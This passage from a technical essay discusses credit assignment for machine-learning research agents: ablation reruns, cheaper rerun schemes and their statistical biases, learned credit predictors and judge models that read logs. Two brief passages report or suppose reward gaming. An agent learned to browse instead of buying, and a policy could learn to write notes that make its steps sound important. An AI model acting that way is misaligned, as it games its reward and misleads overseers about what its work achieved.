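Very little published work reruns machine learning experiments to assign credit, and there appears to be no published case of a research agent trained on credit from such reruns. The cost and randomness of the experiments are more likely reasons for this gap than a lack of interest in credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey that covers work up to July 2026, includes 56 core credit assignment methods for language models.

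The closest example is *MLE-STAR* (2025), which describes an agent for Kaggle-style competitions. The agent writes and runs an ablation script, which tests versions of its current program with different parts changed or removed. It then works on the part that contributes most to the score. The next prompt includes summaries of earlier ablations so that the agent examines other parts. The ablations guide the agent's search within one competition but don't change the model's parameters.

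The part that contributes most isn't always the one with the most room for improvement. In the pizza program, removing the language model might lower the score most, even though the agent has already tuned it well. Another input might contribute nothing because it is badly written. Ablations may also matter less as agents get better. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested four families of additions to machine learning agents and found no statistically significant advantage from them as the underlying coding agent got more freedom.

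Training could use the same kind of ablation to assign credit. Removing five parts from the final program one at a time takes five executions, which would add only a quarter to the number of executions in a 20-step attempt. The training system would then have to match each part to the action that introduced it. Actions that left no code in the final program, such as looking for mislabelled examples, would get no credit even if they influenced every later action. The agent would also have to plan useful ablations, a skill that *AblationBench* (2025) tests using published AI papers.

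### Cheaper reruns and their errors

Rerunning only the uncertain decisions saves the most, but it misses mistakes the policy makes confidently. If a policy chooses a word-count model 99% of the time, a rule based on uncertainty will never test a language model instead. The rule can also waste reruns on choices that don't matter. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that a policy may be very uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same reward, and only moderately uncertain between a good action and a bad one.

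Shared checkpoints save compute when the decision comes late in a long training run. Suppose a run takes ten hours, and after eight hours the agent chooses between two ways to lower the learning rate. Running each option eight times from a checkpoint saved at that point takes 32 machine-hours, compared with 160 if every run starts from scratch. But all 16 runs continue from the same partly trained model, so they only show which option was better for that model. The other option might have been better for a model trained from a different random seed, and the standard error doesn't include this variation between seeds.

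Using the same random seed on both sides can reduce the noise. If the paired rewards have correlation $\rho$, the standard error becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, two pairs of runs are as precise as eight independent runs on each side. But the correlation may be close to zero if the changed decision alters the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

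Smaller reruns, with less data or fewer training steps, use less compute but have all the errors of small runs. They can also change how decisions interact. If the larger model in change A helps only when there is plenty of data, a rerun with little data would show no benefit, and change A would get no credit.

A search program such as AIDE already stores a score for each program and for the revisions made from it, so comparing a program with its revisions takes no extra runs. But each score comes from a single run, and AIDE tends to revise the programs that scored best, some of which scored well by luck. If a program was the best of ten equally good ones and $\sigma$ is one point, its score is about 1.5 points too high on average. A revision that really adds a point would then appear to lose half a point. Rerunning the original program and using its new score in the comparison removes this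 bias and takes one extra run.

A learned model can also predict the credit for each step without reruns. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports large gains with this method in a simulated household but a failure in a simulated online shop. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones. When every step's score was measured against the same baseline, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. A research agent whose early training runs mostly crash could similarly learn to keep reading files.

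### A judge that reads the log

A judge model can assign credit by reading the record of an attempt, which takes one or a few model calls instead of dozens of experiments. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three ways to find the decisive mistake in a failed attempt. The judge can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds the mistake, or repeatedly halve the log, each time choosing the half that contains the mistake. For 20 steps, halving takes at most five decisions.

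*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) measures how often such a judge picks the right step and how often it picks the right agent in a team. The right step is the earliest one whose error caused the failure. This definition suits a crash or a wrong answer better than a mediocre score, which may result from several decisions that were each slightly worse than the alternatives rather than from a single mistake.

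A judge can assign some of the credit by reading the research log. In the pizza example, a judge would see that the score rose from 0.60 to 0.66 after the switch to a language model and barely moved after the agent added the hour of posting. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes training for agents that search the web and write reports, with credit for steps that find evidence a rubric requires. A judge can check for that evidence by reading the page. Giving searches credit for useful pages that the agent opened later improved three of four test scores and lowered the other.

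An experiment's log often doesn't show which decision mattered. For example, one attention window setting had no effect in the NanoGPT speedrun, but a judge reading the log would probably give credit for changing it if a faster run followed. A rerun without that change would show no real difference in speed. The judge also has no evidence about options the agent never tried, and a policy trained on the judge's credit could learn to write notes that make its steps sound important.

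The two approaches can work together, with the judge choosing which decisions to rerun. If it narrows 20 decisions down to two, running 16 continuations for each takes 32 runs instead of 320. But these reruns can't reveal important decisions that the judge missed, so some reruns should go to decisions picked at random.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a method of this kind for agents that look up information. A predictor estimates the credit for decisions, and the system reruns some of them from saved states and uses the measured differences to correct the predictions. This is like the correction for predicted rewards that runs a random share of programs, and it has similar conditions. The system must record how likely each decision was to be selected for a rerun, the saved state must reproduce the original exactly, and the predictor must stay fixed until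 the reruns that test it finish.
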